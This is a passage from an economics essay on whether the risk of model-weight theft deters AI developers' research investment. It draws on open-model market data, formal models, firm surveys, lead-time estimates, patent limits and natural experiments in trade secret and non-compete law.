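Open-weight models provide a partial test of these arguments, because any company may run them and sell the answers, subject to the licence. The number of companies supplying inference through OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 in the year to November 2026. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Fireworks, one of several startups that specialise in running open models, was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customised models alone. That is more than OpenRouter handled a day in total in late November.

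Prices of open-weight models are also more likely to change, as one would expect when many companies can sell the same model. *OpenRouter price changes* (overfeed.news, 2026) tracked 421 paid models for 90 days and found that almost half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6% of the closed ones. Competition between hosts is the most likely explanation, but the site did not record why prices changed.

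Economies of scale do not stop a specialist company from running a model somebody else trained. This weakens Banerjee's argument when the copier can get chips and operate openly. A thief who has to hide is in a worse position than Fireworks, which can sign contracts with chip suppliers and large customers.

Cheap open models had nonetheless taken little of the industry's revenue until recently. The best-known figures come from Mozilla's announcement of its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which put open models at roughly a third of real-world AI use and only 4% of revenue.

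The two numbers seem to come from different studies. Business Standard (2026) reported that open-weight models accounted for nearly a third of the tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025. The 4% matches a working paper by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which also used OpenRouter data. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, wrote that closed models had about 80% of use and 96% of revenue, and cost six times as much as open models on average. Open models therefore had about 20% of use and 4% of revenue, the same figures that the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites from Mozilla's report.

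The 20% figure also fits the price gap that Nagle reported better. If open models have 20% of use and 4% of revenue, closed models earn six times as much per unit of use, which matches that gap. If open models had a third of use, the gap would have to be twelvefold. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) applied the figures to "the world's AI work", but they cover only OpenRouter, which Nagle put at nearly 1% of world spending on access to language models through software.

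Newer data show open models taking a larger share of spending. The data come from Vercel, a software-hosting company that runs a service like OpenRouter's and publishes monthly figures. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports the July figures, and *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports those for August.

| Data | Open models' share of use | Open models' share of spending |
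|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, 2025 (Nagle) | about 20% | 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 (Vercel) | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, August 2026 (Vaughan-Nichols) | 56% | 14% |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 (OpenRouter) | 73% to 78% | just over 25% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, Vercel values each request at the developer's list price, and its open-weight figures count only four Chinese developers. But the figures from both services move in the same direction, and a rise from 4% to over 25% of spending in about a year is large.

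Whether these figures should reassure a developer worried about theft depends on why customers pay more for closed models. They may pay more because closed models are better. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter traffic, found that closed models did the high-value tasks and open models the cheap, high-volume ones. Vercel likewise attributes the premium that Anthropic charges to the difference between what cheap models can do and what its customers need. If so, the market share of weaker open models would understate the danger of theft, because a thief with frontier weights could offer a model as capable as the developer's.

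Vercel's July figures support this reading. Models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with very low prices, processed a quarter of all tokens but gained little revenue. Almost all the growth in spending on open models went to two newer ones, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which could handle long tasks for software agents that closed models had previously done. Customers paid more than eleven times DeepSeek's rate for them.

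The other possible reason is that customers buy complementary assets along with the model. Nagle and Yue found that software developers kept choosing closed models even when an open one scored better and cost less. Nagle suggested several causes, including the cost of switching, trust in established brands, contractual assurances, and unease about models from China. Similarly, Mozilla's survey found that 79% of developers used open models but only 51% had put them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. The firm that ran the survey blamed a lack of mature tools and support more than the models themselves. If these explanations are right, a stolen model would sell badly even if it were as good as the original.

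Switching costs look low on services like Vercel's. Export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for three weeks in June 2026. When it came back, its use returned to the old level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before, so many earlier customers had evidently switched to something else. Benchmarks can miss differences that matter in daily use, so some customers who seemed to reject a cheaper model with better scores may have chosen the one that worked better for them.

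A growing market has softened the effect so far. Total spending on OpenRouter rose 8.4-fold between early January and late November 2026. Closed models' revenue there must have grown at least about sixfold, even if they took all of the spending in January. They might have earned more without the competition, but nobody has measured how much more.

### Formal models of openness

A few economists have modelled what a developer gains and loses by sharing its technology. They study voluntary sharing, but what the developer loses to competitors is similar when the technology is stolen.

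Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, modelled an established developer, a later entrant, and a customer that builds a product on one of their models. In the first period only the established developer is available. The more open it is, the more cheaply the customer can adapt its model, but the more the entrant learns. In the second period the customer can switch. Its cost of reaching product quality Q is

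with the established developer: c × Q² / [(1 + k × α) × (1 + η₂)]

with the entrant: c × Q² / [(1 + η₁) × (1 + η₂′)]

Here c is a constant, η₁ is the established developer's openness in the first period, and η₂ and η₂′ are the two developers' openness in the second. The variable α is how much people used the product in the first period, and k measures how much that experience lowers the cost of adapting the same model again. If both developers charge the same fee and are equally open in the second period, the customer stays with the established one when k × α is greater than η₁, that is, when what the customer has learned by using the model outweighs what the entrant has learned from it.

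Suppose k × α is 0.5 and η₁ is 0.2, so the customer stays. The customer would leave if a theft gave the entrant as much as an openness of 0.8 would. Theft is worse for the developer than choosing to be more open, because openness also helps the first-period customer and so raises α.

Xu and colleagues found that the best policy depends on k. When experience matters little, the developer expects to lose the customer anyway, so it makes its model more open and charges a high fee while it can. When experience matters a lot, the developer can safely make its model more open and charge a low fee to increase use. In between, it restricts openness to hold the entrant back, even though this reduces its revenue today. By the same logic, developers in this middle group would lose most from theft, because their customers are loyal enough to be worth keeping but could still be lost to the entrant.

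Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, fitted an economic model to data from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish open AI models. They estimated that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost. Companies that publish their AI models must therefore expect a later gain, which in the economic model comes from learning how other companies adapt and use them. The estimates are preliminary, and because they assume that the owners chose sensibly, they cannot show whether openness is profitable. A company whose AI model was stolen would also bear the cost of helping its competitors, but it would see much less of the later gain because the thief has reason to hide what it does with the model.

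Jamison and Yu describe two more studies that fit Teece's framework. In Leisten's economic model, publishing the weights can be the most profitable choice for a company that earns enough from complementary services such as hosting. This result formally supports the idea that companies that give their weights away earn their return elsewhere. Habibi found that the incentive to publish may weaken as an AI model gets closer to the frontier.

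### Buying the assets, and developers that cannot

Teece's framework implies that a developer worried about copying should own the things a copier would need. Suppose a developer has $1 billion to invest. More training would bring in $1.5 billion if nobody copied the model, and a data centre would bring in $1.3 billion either way. If the developer expects no copying, it invests in training. If it expects copiers to take 40% of the income from training, that income falls to $0.9 billion, so the risk of theft leads it to invest the same $1 billion in the data centre instead.

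The developer could also serve its customers from a rented data centre, but the owner of a scarce asset can raise the rent once a tenant depends on it. This gives the developer a reason for vertical integration, which means buying its suppliers or building what they provide. It can also integrate towards the customer by making the apps people use to access the model.

Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued that power in the industry is already moving to the software around the model, which controls the model's inputs, memory and actions. Closed versions of this software make money by being hard for customers to leave. Mozilla has a stake in the argument because it campaigns for open alternatives. If Krikorian is right, though, a stolen model would be worth less to customers who have built their work around the developer's software.

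Integration also has drawbacks. When Xu and colleagues let the established developer merge with its customer, the merger helped only if experience with the model mattered a lot. Otherwise it reduced investment, and the merged firm gave up the chance to use a more efficient entrant's model. Developers also have reasons unrelated to theft for owning infrastructure, such as a chip shortage, so their heavy spending on it is weak evidence that they fear being copied.

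Under this framework, some developers are much more exposed to theft than others. A company that owns data centres and popular apps can have its weights stolen and keep most of its business. A company that rents its computing, sells only access to a model and has no well-known product depends almost entirely on having a better model than anyone else. It may also be unable to afford the strongest security, which would give large companies another advantage.

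Specialised scientific models may also be exposed. Azoulay and colleagues noted that in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, most training data has been public, users are technically skilled, and academic groups have been able to afford the computing. A skilled laboratory that obtained such a model would need little else from its developer.

The extreme case is a group of strangers who train a model together on their own computers. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, argued that such a group cannot recover hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs if any member can leave with the full weights. Each member could then sell access alone, and the group has no brand or data centre of its own to give it an advantage. They propose giving each member only a piece of the model and repeatedly altering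 the pieces so that those from different times are incompatible. In tests on two small models, an attacker who used further training to repair a mismatched set needed at least 60% as much training data as starting from scratch. A theft would then save at most about 40% of the training, whereas an ordinary theft of weights saves all of it.

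## Surveys: how firms say they protect the returns on research

Teece's framework implies that a firm can profit from research that others can copy, as long as it has something else they lack. Since the early 1980s, economists and statistical agencies have asked firms how they protect the returns on their research. Firms usually rank patents low, well below being first to market. In the earliest large survey, firms rated secrecy as more effective for production methods, which customers never handle, than for products. Frontier developers likewise don't give customers copies of their models.

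### The Yale survey

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, surveyed 650 senior research managers in 130 lines of American manufacturing. Each manager described their industry as a whole, so nobody had to reveal their own company's practices. The managers rated six ways of protecting a new product or manufacturing process from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

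| Method of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |

The learning curve is the fall in a firm's costs as it gains experience. Firms rank sales and service first among the ways to protect the returns on products, which supports Teece's view that complementary assets matter.

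Secrecy protects processes better than patents do, but not products. Levin and colleagues explain that a firm can keep a process inside the factory, but wants to advertise a new product and get it to customers, who can then take it apart.

Drug companies were the exception, rating product patents 6.5. Theirs was the only one of the 18 most heavily sampled industries in which most managers rated product patents above every other method. This is probably because anyone can check whether two molecules are identical. It is much harder to prove that parts of two complicated machines do the same work in the same way, and computer makers rated product patents only 3.4. Across all industries, the most serious weakness of patents was that competitors could legally "invent around" them.

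Copying was usually slow and expensive even without a patent. In 110 of 127 industries, the typical answer was that copying a major unpatented process would cost a competitor more than half of what the innovator had spent on research. In 84 of 129 industries, the typical answer was that it would take one to three years. Those delays probably explain much of the value managers saw in lead time. A thief who copies a model's weights avoids both the delay and the research cost, so the survey is a better guide to lawful imitation of AI than to weight theft.

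Most industries had at least one method that worked well. Only 11 of the 130 rated no method of protecting products above 5, though 34 rated no method of protecting processes above 5. Industries that rated secrecy highly for processes also tended to rate lead time and the learning curve highly, as one would expect if secrecy helps to preserve a lead. If so, a theft might weaken several protections at once.

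### Later surveys

*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 Carnegie Mellon University survey of 1,478 American manufacturing laboratories. Respondents gave the percentage of their laboratory's recent innovations that each method had protected effectively, rather than a rating on a seven-point scale. For products, the averages were 53% for lead time, 51% for secrecy and 35% for patents. For processes, they were 51% for secrecy, 43% for manufacturing capabilities, 38% for lead time and 23% for patents.

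Secrecy had therefore risen from last place for protecting products in the Yale survey to almost first. Some of the change may come from the new question. In pharmaceuticals, patents protected about half of new products, which was well above the average for patents but slightly less than secrecy protected.

European firms gave similar answers on patents. Arundel (2001) compared how up to 2,849 firms that did research rated secrecy and patents in the 1993 Community Innovation Survey, an official survey of businesses. In every size class, more firms rated secrecy above patents than the reverse.

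The most recent American figures are for 2022 and come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a government agency. Its *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies* covers firms with at least ten employees that spent $50,000 or more on research. The table below gives the share of firms in selected industries that called each protection "very important". Utility patents cover how an invention works rather than how it looks.

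| Industry | Trade secrets | Utility patents |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | 45.5% | 28.1% |
| Pharmaceuticals and medicines | 64.7% | 59.2% |
| Biotechnology research | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 48.9% | 31.1% |
| Data processing and hosting | 47.8% | 25.0% |
| Software publishers | 45.0% | 16.2% |
| Finance and insurance | 80.4% | 5.9% |

Pharmaceutical firms are still about twice as likely as the average firm to value patents, but slightly more of them value trade secrets than patents. This doesn't contradict the Yale result, because NCSES did not separate products from processes and a firm could call both protections very important. The exact percentage deserves little weight, because the National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026) uses a different NCSES table and reports that 34% of pharmaceutical firms consider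 utility patents very important.

Software publishers are among the closest matches to AI developers, and almost three times as many of them value trade secrets as value patents. Even more of them, 51.5%, value trademarks, which again suggests that reputation is worth protecting. Finance may be another useful comparison, because a trading firm, like an AI developer, can earn money from a method without showing it to customers.

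NCSES asked the same question for 2018, when 51.7% of firms called trade secrets very important and 31.3% called utility patents very important. Both figures had fallen by 2022, so there is no sign that firms were replacing patents with secrecy. NCSES did not ask about intellectual property in the 2023 survey.

Surveys that ask only about firms engaged in research overstate how much protection the average business uses. NCSES's *Companies with intellectual property protection methods, by industry* covers nearly 4.9 million American companies in 2021. Of these, 1.6% used utility patents, 7.3% used trade secrets, and 13.9% had nondisclosure agreements or contracts that stopped staff from joining competitors.

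But the few firms that patent do most of the research. In *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability*, Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2025) used official American survey data from 2008 to 2015 and found that 1.4% of firms obtained patents, and that these firms accounted for 87% of research spending. They also found that firms which valued one kind of legal protection tended to value the others, so patents and secrecy do not look like close substitutes.

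Larger firms valued every kind of protection more, while a firm's age made no difference. The difference by size also appears in the 2022 figures, where 27.3% of companies with 10 to 19 employees called utility patents very important, compared with 58.3% of those with at least 25,000. AI developers may therefore file more patents as they grow, even if patents remain a weak protection for their models.

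As Mezzanotti and Simcoe point out, these official American surveys leave out lead time and complementary capabilities. Secrecy ranks above patents in the results, but we can't tell from them whether it still ranks below lead time.

### What managers' answers cannot show

A rating of how well secrecy works is a poor measure of how much research depends on it. Two firms could each spend $100 million on research and call secrecy very important. Without secrecy, the first would lose money on new projects and cancel them all, while the second would earn less but still find all of its projects worthwhile. So secrecy would support $100 million of research at the first firm and none at the second, even though both gave it the same rating.

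Edwin Mansfield came closer to the right question by asking firms whether patents had been essential to developing or marketing their inventions. According to Levin and colleagues, drugs were the only one of Mansfield's 12 industries in which firms considered patents essential for most inventions. Chemicals were the only other industry in which the share reached 30%. These answers are still managers' opinions about what would have happened without patents, and they don't cover theft. An equivalent question about theft is which training runs a developer would have cancelled or reduced if it had expected somebody to copy the result.

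Levin and colleagues also cite a study by F. M. Scherer, which found that court orders forcing American firms to license their patents did not discourage research spending. Most managers in the Yale survey agreed that such orders did little to weaken patents. This is some evidence that firms can lose exclusive rights without cutting research. But a firm under such an order could still collect royalties and keep its unpatented know-how secret, whereas a victim of theft gets no royalties and may have lost the know-how too.

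The surveys have two further weaknesses that matter for AI. Managers rated the protection of innovations that existed, so projects that firms abandoned for fear of copying are hard to detect in their answers. The Yale sample also left out firms without publicly traded shares, and therefore many start-ups. Levin and colleagues suspected that patents matter more to such firms, because they often cannot afford a large sales and service operation.

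Managers also disagreed a lot within the same industry, partly because people use a seven-point scale differently. The broad ranking stayed the same when Levin and colleagues weighted the answers in other ways, but small differences between scores mean little. Firms' answers about patents, at least, match their behaviour. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that firms that called patents important obtained many more of them. There is no comparable record of secrets, and estimating how secrecy law changes research spending requires natural experiments.

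### Where frontier AI fits

A closed frontier model is more like a process than a product, because the developer sells only the model's answers, much as a chemical company sells plastic and keeps the plant. Judging by the Yale ratings, secrecy should therefore protect it fairly well. Publishing the weights makes the model more like a product, which anyone can take apart.

The comparison does not hold for distillation. Managers in the Yale survey rated reverse engineering, or learning how something works by examining it, at 4.83 as a way to learn about rivals' products and 4.07 for their processes. A piece of plastic usually reveals only part of how it was made, while a model's answers contain much more of what a rival wants to reproduce.

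### Lead time in months

Epoch AI has estimated lead time by combining many benchmark scores into a single index and measuring how long one group of models takes to match another. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. The two figures cover different models and periods, so they do not conflict.

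Both estimates predate the release of Kimi K3. If that model reached the frontier, as Axios reported, the lead over open models is now very short for at least some tasks. Benchmarks can make a follower look closer than it is, because developers know what the tests contain and can train for them. A lead may last longer on lengthy or unusual tasks that few benchmarks cover.

Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier version lost half its revenue share in twelve weeks. That is close to Epoch AI's three months, but the two numbers measure different things, because some of the models that displaced the version were better than it. Both are far shorter than the one to three years that most manufacturers expected a rival to need to match a major process.

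A developer has less to lose from theft when its lead over competitors is short. If competitors will match a model in seven months, and a thief needs two months to obtain chips and sign up customers, a theft on the day of release shortens the lead by at most five months. If the lead is only three months, the developer loses one month of exclusive sales. An earlier theft does more damage, because a thief who takes the model two months before release can be ready to sell it on release day and remove the whole lead.

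These measured gaps include the effects of copying. Some followers have trained on the leaders' answers, and all of them can learn from published research and new recruits. Nobody knows how long the lead would be without unauthorised distillation. Copying may have shortened it to seven months, so we can't infer from a seven-month gap that copying does little harm.

### What developers stopped publishing

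OpenAI used to describe its models in detail. Its GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), disclosed that the largest version had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. It also listed the main sources of training text and the weight each received in training.

Three years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, architecture, dataset construction and training method, as well as the hardware and computing power used to train it. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at that point, though he expected safety to become more important later.

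Other companies have also become less open. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored major developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Some of the fall reflects tougher criteria and the addition of less open companies, so it overstates how much any one developer changed.

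Developers of open-weight models often publish more. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) explains the architecture and gives the number of chip-hours used in training, but discloses much less about the training data. So even a company that releases its weights may keep secret part of how it trained the model.

The change at OpenAI is good evidence that competition pushes developers towards secrecy, but weaker evidence about theft, because a company that stops publishing also keeps its methods from rivals who would have read them lawfully. Developers also restrict what customers can see, for instance by hiding some of a model's reasoning.

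The Yale survey gives some support to Arrow's point that staff take knowledge with them when they leave. Managers rated hiring a rival's research staff at about 4 on average as a way to learn its technology, but ratings differed widely between industries. In one group of 43 industries, managers rated hiring as the most effective way to learn about a new process, at 5.1, followed by conversations with the rival's employees, at 4.8. AI probably belongs with these industries, since the leading AI companies recruit from one another.

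Dario Amodei and several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They already knew how to train a large language model, so they didn't need to take any files. California, where both companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. A nondisclosure agreement can still forbid employees to reveal particular secrets, but they keep their general skill and their sense of which experiments are likely to fail.

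A developer can respond by telling fewer of its staff how everything works. That makes leaks less likely, but researchers then repeat each other's failed experiments and miss ideas that would help them. Secrecy can therefore reduce the return on research even when it keeps rivals out.

### Why patents offer little protection

In its patent report *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the World Intellectual Property Organization (2024) counted about 54,000 inventions in generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content) with patent applications filed between 2014 and 2023. More than 38,000 came from China. Tencent led with 2,074, followed by the insurer Ping An and the search company Baidu. Alphabet and Microsoft were in the top ten, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not.

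Patent counts are a poor measure of who leads the field. The National Science Board notes that firms also seek patents to block rivals, strengthen their position in negotiations and attract investors, and that many valuable inventions have no patent. OpenAI has promised to use its patents only defensively, which rules out suing a rival merely for using a patented method.

Disclosure is one obstacle to patenting. A patent application must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the United States normally publishes applications 18 months after filing. Zhang and colleagues estimated that inherited capability loses 40% to 50% of its value a year. If a single method loses value at the same rate, 35% to 46% of its value remains when the application is published. The developer would be revealing a method that is still valuable to rivals, often before it had an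 enforceable patent.

Enforcement is harder still. A drug company can buy a competitor's pill and test it, but an AI developer can't enter a competitor's data centre to see how it cleaned its data or rewarded its model during training. It may also be impossible to tell from the finished model which method produced it. An American patent may not apply to a rival abroad. Rivals can often avoid a patent by changing the method slightly, and managers in the Yale survey considered this an even greater problem for processes than for products.

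Google's experience with the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, suggests that a patent may achieve little. Google researchers published the design in 2017 and the company obtained a patent on it in 2019, but the patent did not preserve Google's lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and many others built their businesses on transformers. Google may have had good reasons not to enforce the patent, including the risk that rivals would sue in return.

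### Why methods may be worth more than one set of weights

Weak patents and the movement of staff matter more if a developer's lead comes from its methods. In the December 2026 post on measuring model capabilities, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress (better ways of turning a given amount of computing power into a capable model) has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 calculations in training, and outsiders had usually overestimated the amount.

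In a hypothetical case, better methods cut the cost of training a model of given ability by three quarters each year, so a developer can spend $1 billion to train a model that would cost a rival with year-old methods $4 billion. If the rival steals the weights, it gets that one model without paying for the training run. If it steals the methods, it still has to pay $1 billion, but it saves $3 billion and can use what it has learned on its next model too. A year later, the leader will have found further improvements, and the rival will be one year behind instead of the two it would have been without the stolen methods.

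A company with a large data centre and mediocre researchers would gain a great deal from stolen methods, while a criminal group with few chips would gain more from stolen weights. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits Denain and Wu's finding that experiments cost much more than final training runs.

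## Natural experiments: trade secret law, espionage and research spending

A natural experiment is an event that changes conditions for some firms but not others, for reasons largely unrelated to the firms. American trade secret law has produced many of them because the states have made most of the rules. When one state changes its rules, researchers can measure what firms did instead of relying on what firms say in surveys.

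### How the comparison works

Suppose a court in Illinois makes it easier to protect trade secrets. Over the next few years, the average Illinois firm's research spending rises from $100 million to $112 million a year, while the average for similar firms in Wisconsin rises from $100 million to $108 million. Spending by the Illinois firms would probably have risen by about $8 million anyway, so the estimated effect of the ruling is the other $4 million. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

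The method assumes that firms in both states would have followed the same trend without the ruling. Economists can check whether they did so before it. The evidence is stronger when several states change their laws at different times, because a local boom is unlikely to coincide with each change. A harder problem is that a state may strengthen its law because its research companies are growing and ask for protection. Some economists therefore prefer to study court rulings, since judges are less exposed to lobbying than legislators.

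### Trade secret statutes

Before the 1980s, American protection for trade secrets came from court decisions, and some states had few or none. In 1979 a national body that drafts model laws published the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, and 44 states had adopted it by 2010. The Act removed the requirement that the owner be using the secret continuously in its business. It also made improperly acquiring a secret a civil wrong, even if the thief had not yet used it. Both changes would matter to an AI developer, which has many research results it is not using and might catch a thief before the stolen model goes on sale.

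The economist Ivan Png scored each state's law from 0 to 1 on six features, such as how long an owner has to sue and how much it can claim in damages. The Act raised Illinois's score from 0 to 0.70 but California's only from 0.22 to 0.47, because California courts already gave some protection. Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, used these scores to study research spending by American companies between 1979 and 1998. The Act raised spending by 3.2% at the average pharmaceutical company and by 3.1% at the average maker of computers and office equipment. Spending did not change significantly at makers of soaps and cleaners or of industrial machinery. The increase was concentrated among larger companies and in high-tech industries, the closest matches to AI developers in this sample.

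Companies also changed how they protected their results. In a companion paper, *Secrecy and Patents*, Png estimated that the Act reduced patenting by 38.6% after one year and by less in later years. Because states might have passed the Act for reasons connected with patenting, Png used three other uniform laws from the same period to predict which states would adopt it.

Png explains the pattern with a model in which a product combines several technologies and a competitor must reproduce all of them to enter the market. Stronger secrecy law encourages companies to keep more of the technologies secret, which reduces patents immediately. It also makes more products worth launching, and each new product brings some patents, but this effect takes longer. The fall in patents therefore mostly reflects a change in how companies protected their technology and is poor evidence that they invented less.

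The move to secrecy harms everyone else, since other inventors learn from patents how things work. Ganglmair and Reimers (2024) found in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* that the Act reduced patents on processes more than patents on products. A closed frontier model resembles a process, so stronger trade secret law would probably make developers publish even less.

Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act in 2016. Hussinger (2026) found in *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?* that more firms declared trade secrets afterwards. Firms in service industries also declared them more heavily, while manufacturers did not. These are changes in what firms report, and a firm can declare a secret it has had for years.

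Fear of leaks can also stop a firm from using its best methods. INSEAD Knowledge's *Want more innovation*, by one of the two researchers behind a study of the American oil industry, describes companies that hold back their most advanced techniques because using them means sharing them with staff and contractors. The researchers concluded that stronger trade secret protection can lead firms to innovate more and share more with other companies, although the federal trade secret law did little to raise the productivity of the wells they studied. The AI equivalent would be a developer that trains a very good model but doesn't sell access to it for fear of theft. That fear would reduce the developer's earnings even if its training budget stayed high.

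### Stopping staff from joining a rival

In 1994 William Redmond, who managed sports drinks at PepsiCo, accepted a job at a competitor, Quaker. He had never signed a non-compete agreement and had promised Quaker in writing not to disclose anyone else's secrets. A court still barred him from the job until May 1995 because it thought he could not do the work without relying on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans. Lawyers call this reasoning the inevitable disclosure doctrine. Courts in several other states later adopted it, and courts elsewhere rejected it.

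Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade secrets and innovation*, followed 353,889 American inventors between 1976 and 2003. They counted each inventor's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. In states that adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine, this measure fell by 4% to 6% over the next two to four years, relative to inventors elsewhere. When they compared Illinois, where the PepsiCo case arose, with only seven other Midwestern states, the fall was 7%. Rulings against the doctrine had no effect, as expected, because they left existing practice in place.

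By the fifth year the effect was no longer statistically significant. The data then included only 11,777 of the inventors who had lived through a change in the law, down from 23,527 in the second year, so the later estimate is less precise. Inventors may also have adapted to the change.

Some of the fall came from companies switching from patents to secrecy, but Contigiani and colleagues also found a fall among inventions where such a switch was unlikely. They thought the most plausible cause was that inventors who cannot easily change jobs are less motivated, because they gain less from work that would impress other employers. They could not test this explanation sharply.

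Patents per inventor do not directly measure research spending. Kannan, Pinheiro and Turtle (2022), in *A Spanner in the Works*, found that companies in states that adopted the doctrine increased capital expenditure, such as spending on equipment, by 3.5% but did not increase research spending. In their model, restrictions on changing jobs give employers more power over pay and make staff costlier to replace, so firms rely more on machines. If that is right, the extra investment had little to do with better protection for trade secrets.

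In a non-compete agreement, an employee promises not to join or start a competing business for some time after leaving. State courts differ in how readily they enforce these agreements. *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers, 2024) combined changes in enforcement with employment histories from LinkedIn. When enforcement became stricter, fewer people left their jobs. Established companies that depended on highly skilled staff invested more in physical capital, but fewer new firms entered the same sectors.

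Jeffers's 2018 draft gives the size of these changes, though the published figures may differ. It used seven state supreme court rulings and one new law, all between 2008 and 2014, and covered 52 million workers. Stricter enforcement raised yearly investment by $8,000 to $10,000 for every $100,000 of capital that a skill-intensive company owned, and reduced the entry of new firms by 17%. Jeffers calculated that listed companies added roughly $2 million of investment for each new firm that did not appear.

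Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found an even sharper contrast between research spending and patents at established companies. They scored how enforceable noncompetes were in every state for each year from 1991 to 2014. An average-sized increase in enforceability raised research spending at listed companies by 10.4% but reduced their patents by 26.8%. Statewide, citation-weighted patents fell by 16% to 18%, and the effect lasted at least ten years.

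Johnson and colleagues tested whether companies were just keeping more inventions secret. They looked at drugs and medical devices, where firms patent nearly every new product because competitors can take it apart. Patenting fell a lot there too, though the statistical support was weaker. Companies were also no more likely to mention valuable trade secrets in their annual reports. Invention itself therefore seems to have fallen.

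Stricter enforcement probably reduces patenting because people carry ideas with them when they change jobs. It reduced patents that drew on other companies' work twice as much as patents that did not, and it affected start-ups about twice as much as other firms. The lost inventions did not turn up in other states. Johnson and colleagues estimated that if every state tightened its rules by the average amount, patenting in a typical field of technology would fall by 23%, slightly more than when one state acts alone.

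| Study | Change in the law | Spending by existing companies | Invention and new firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Png | Uniform Trade Secrets Act | Research up about 3% in two high-tech industries | Patents down 38.6% after a year, largely a switch to secrecy |
| Contigiani and colleagues | Inevitable disclosure | Not measured | Patents per inventor down 4% to 6% |
| Kannan and colleagues | Inevitable disclosure | Capital spending up 3.5%, no rise in research | Not measured |
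| Jeffers | Non-compete agreements | Capital investment up | New firms down 17% (2018 draft) |
| Johnson and colleagues | Non-compete agreements | Research up 10.4%, capital investment unchanged | Patents down 26.8% at the same companies |

The studies differ on how companies spent the extra money. Jeffers found more physical investment and no change in research, while Johnson and colleagues found the reverse. They used different legal changes and different methods for deciding which state's rules applied to a company with offices in many states. This difference matters less for AI than for most industries, because a training run needs both expensive equipment and expensive researchers.

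Png's result is the most relevant to expected theft because the Uniform Trade Secrets Act dealt mainly with secrets, so a rise in research spending probably reflects better protection against copying. Rules on changing jobs also affect pay, recruitment and the flow of ideas from other companies, and nobody has fully separated those effects from the fear of leaks. Even if these rules raise investment, companies may not have been very worried about losing their secrets.

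### What East Germany gained by stealing

Changes in the law make leaks a little more or less likely, whereas East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, stole Western technology on a large scale in the 1970s and 1980s. The Stasi kept a detailed log of what it stole, which survived the fall of the regime largely by luck. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the log to measure what the thefts were worth to East Germany.

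According to Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 working paper, the log lists 189,725 pieces of information that informants delivered between 1970 and 1989, with the date, the informant's code name and keywords for the contents. Many of the informants were mid-ranking engineers at Western companies. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match each item to an industry, and calculated each industry's total factor productivity (its output from a given amount of labour and capital) in East and West Germany. They then tested whether East German industries that received more stolen information narrowed the productivity gap with their Western counterparts, allowing for research on both sides and how far behind each industry had started.

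The Stasi may have targeted industries that East Germany was about to expand anyway, which would make espionage appear to cause growth that it did not. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only informants who were already active when the period began, and again using cases where an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both versions gave somewhat larger effects than the main analysis. They also found no effect of espionage on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, which had no access to the stolen material.

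According to ITIF (2022), an American think tank, the main result of the published version is that an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of stolen information narrowed the productivity gap by 7.3 percentage points. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* reports that one standard deviation in the working paper was about 1.4 extra items per million euros of an industry's output.

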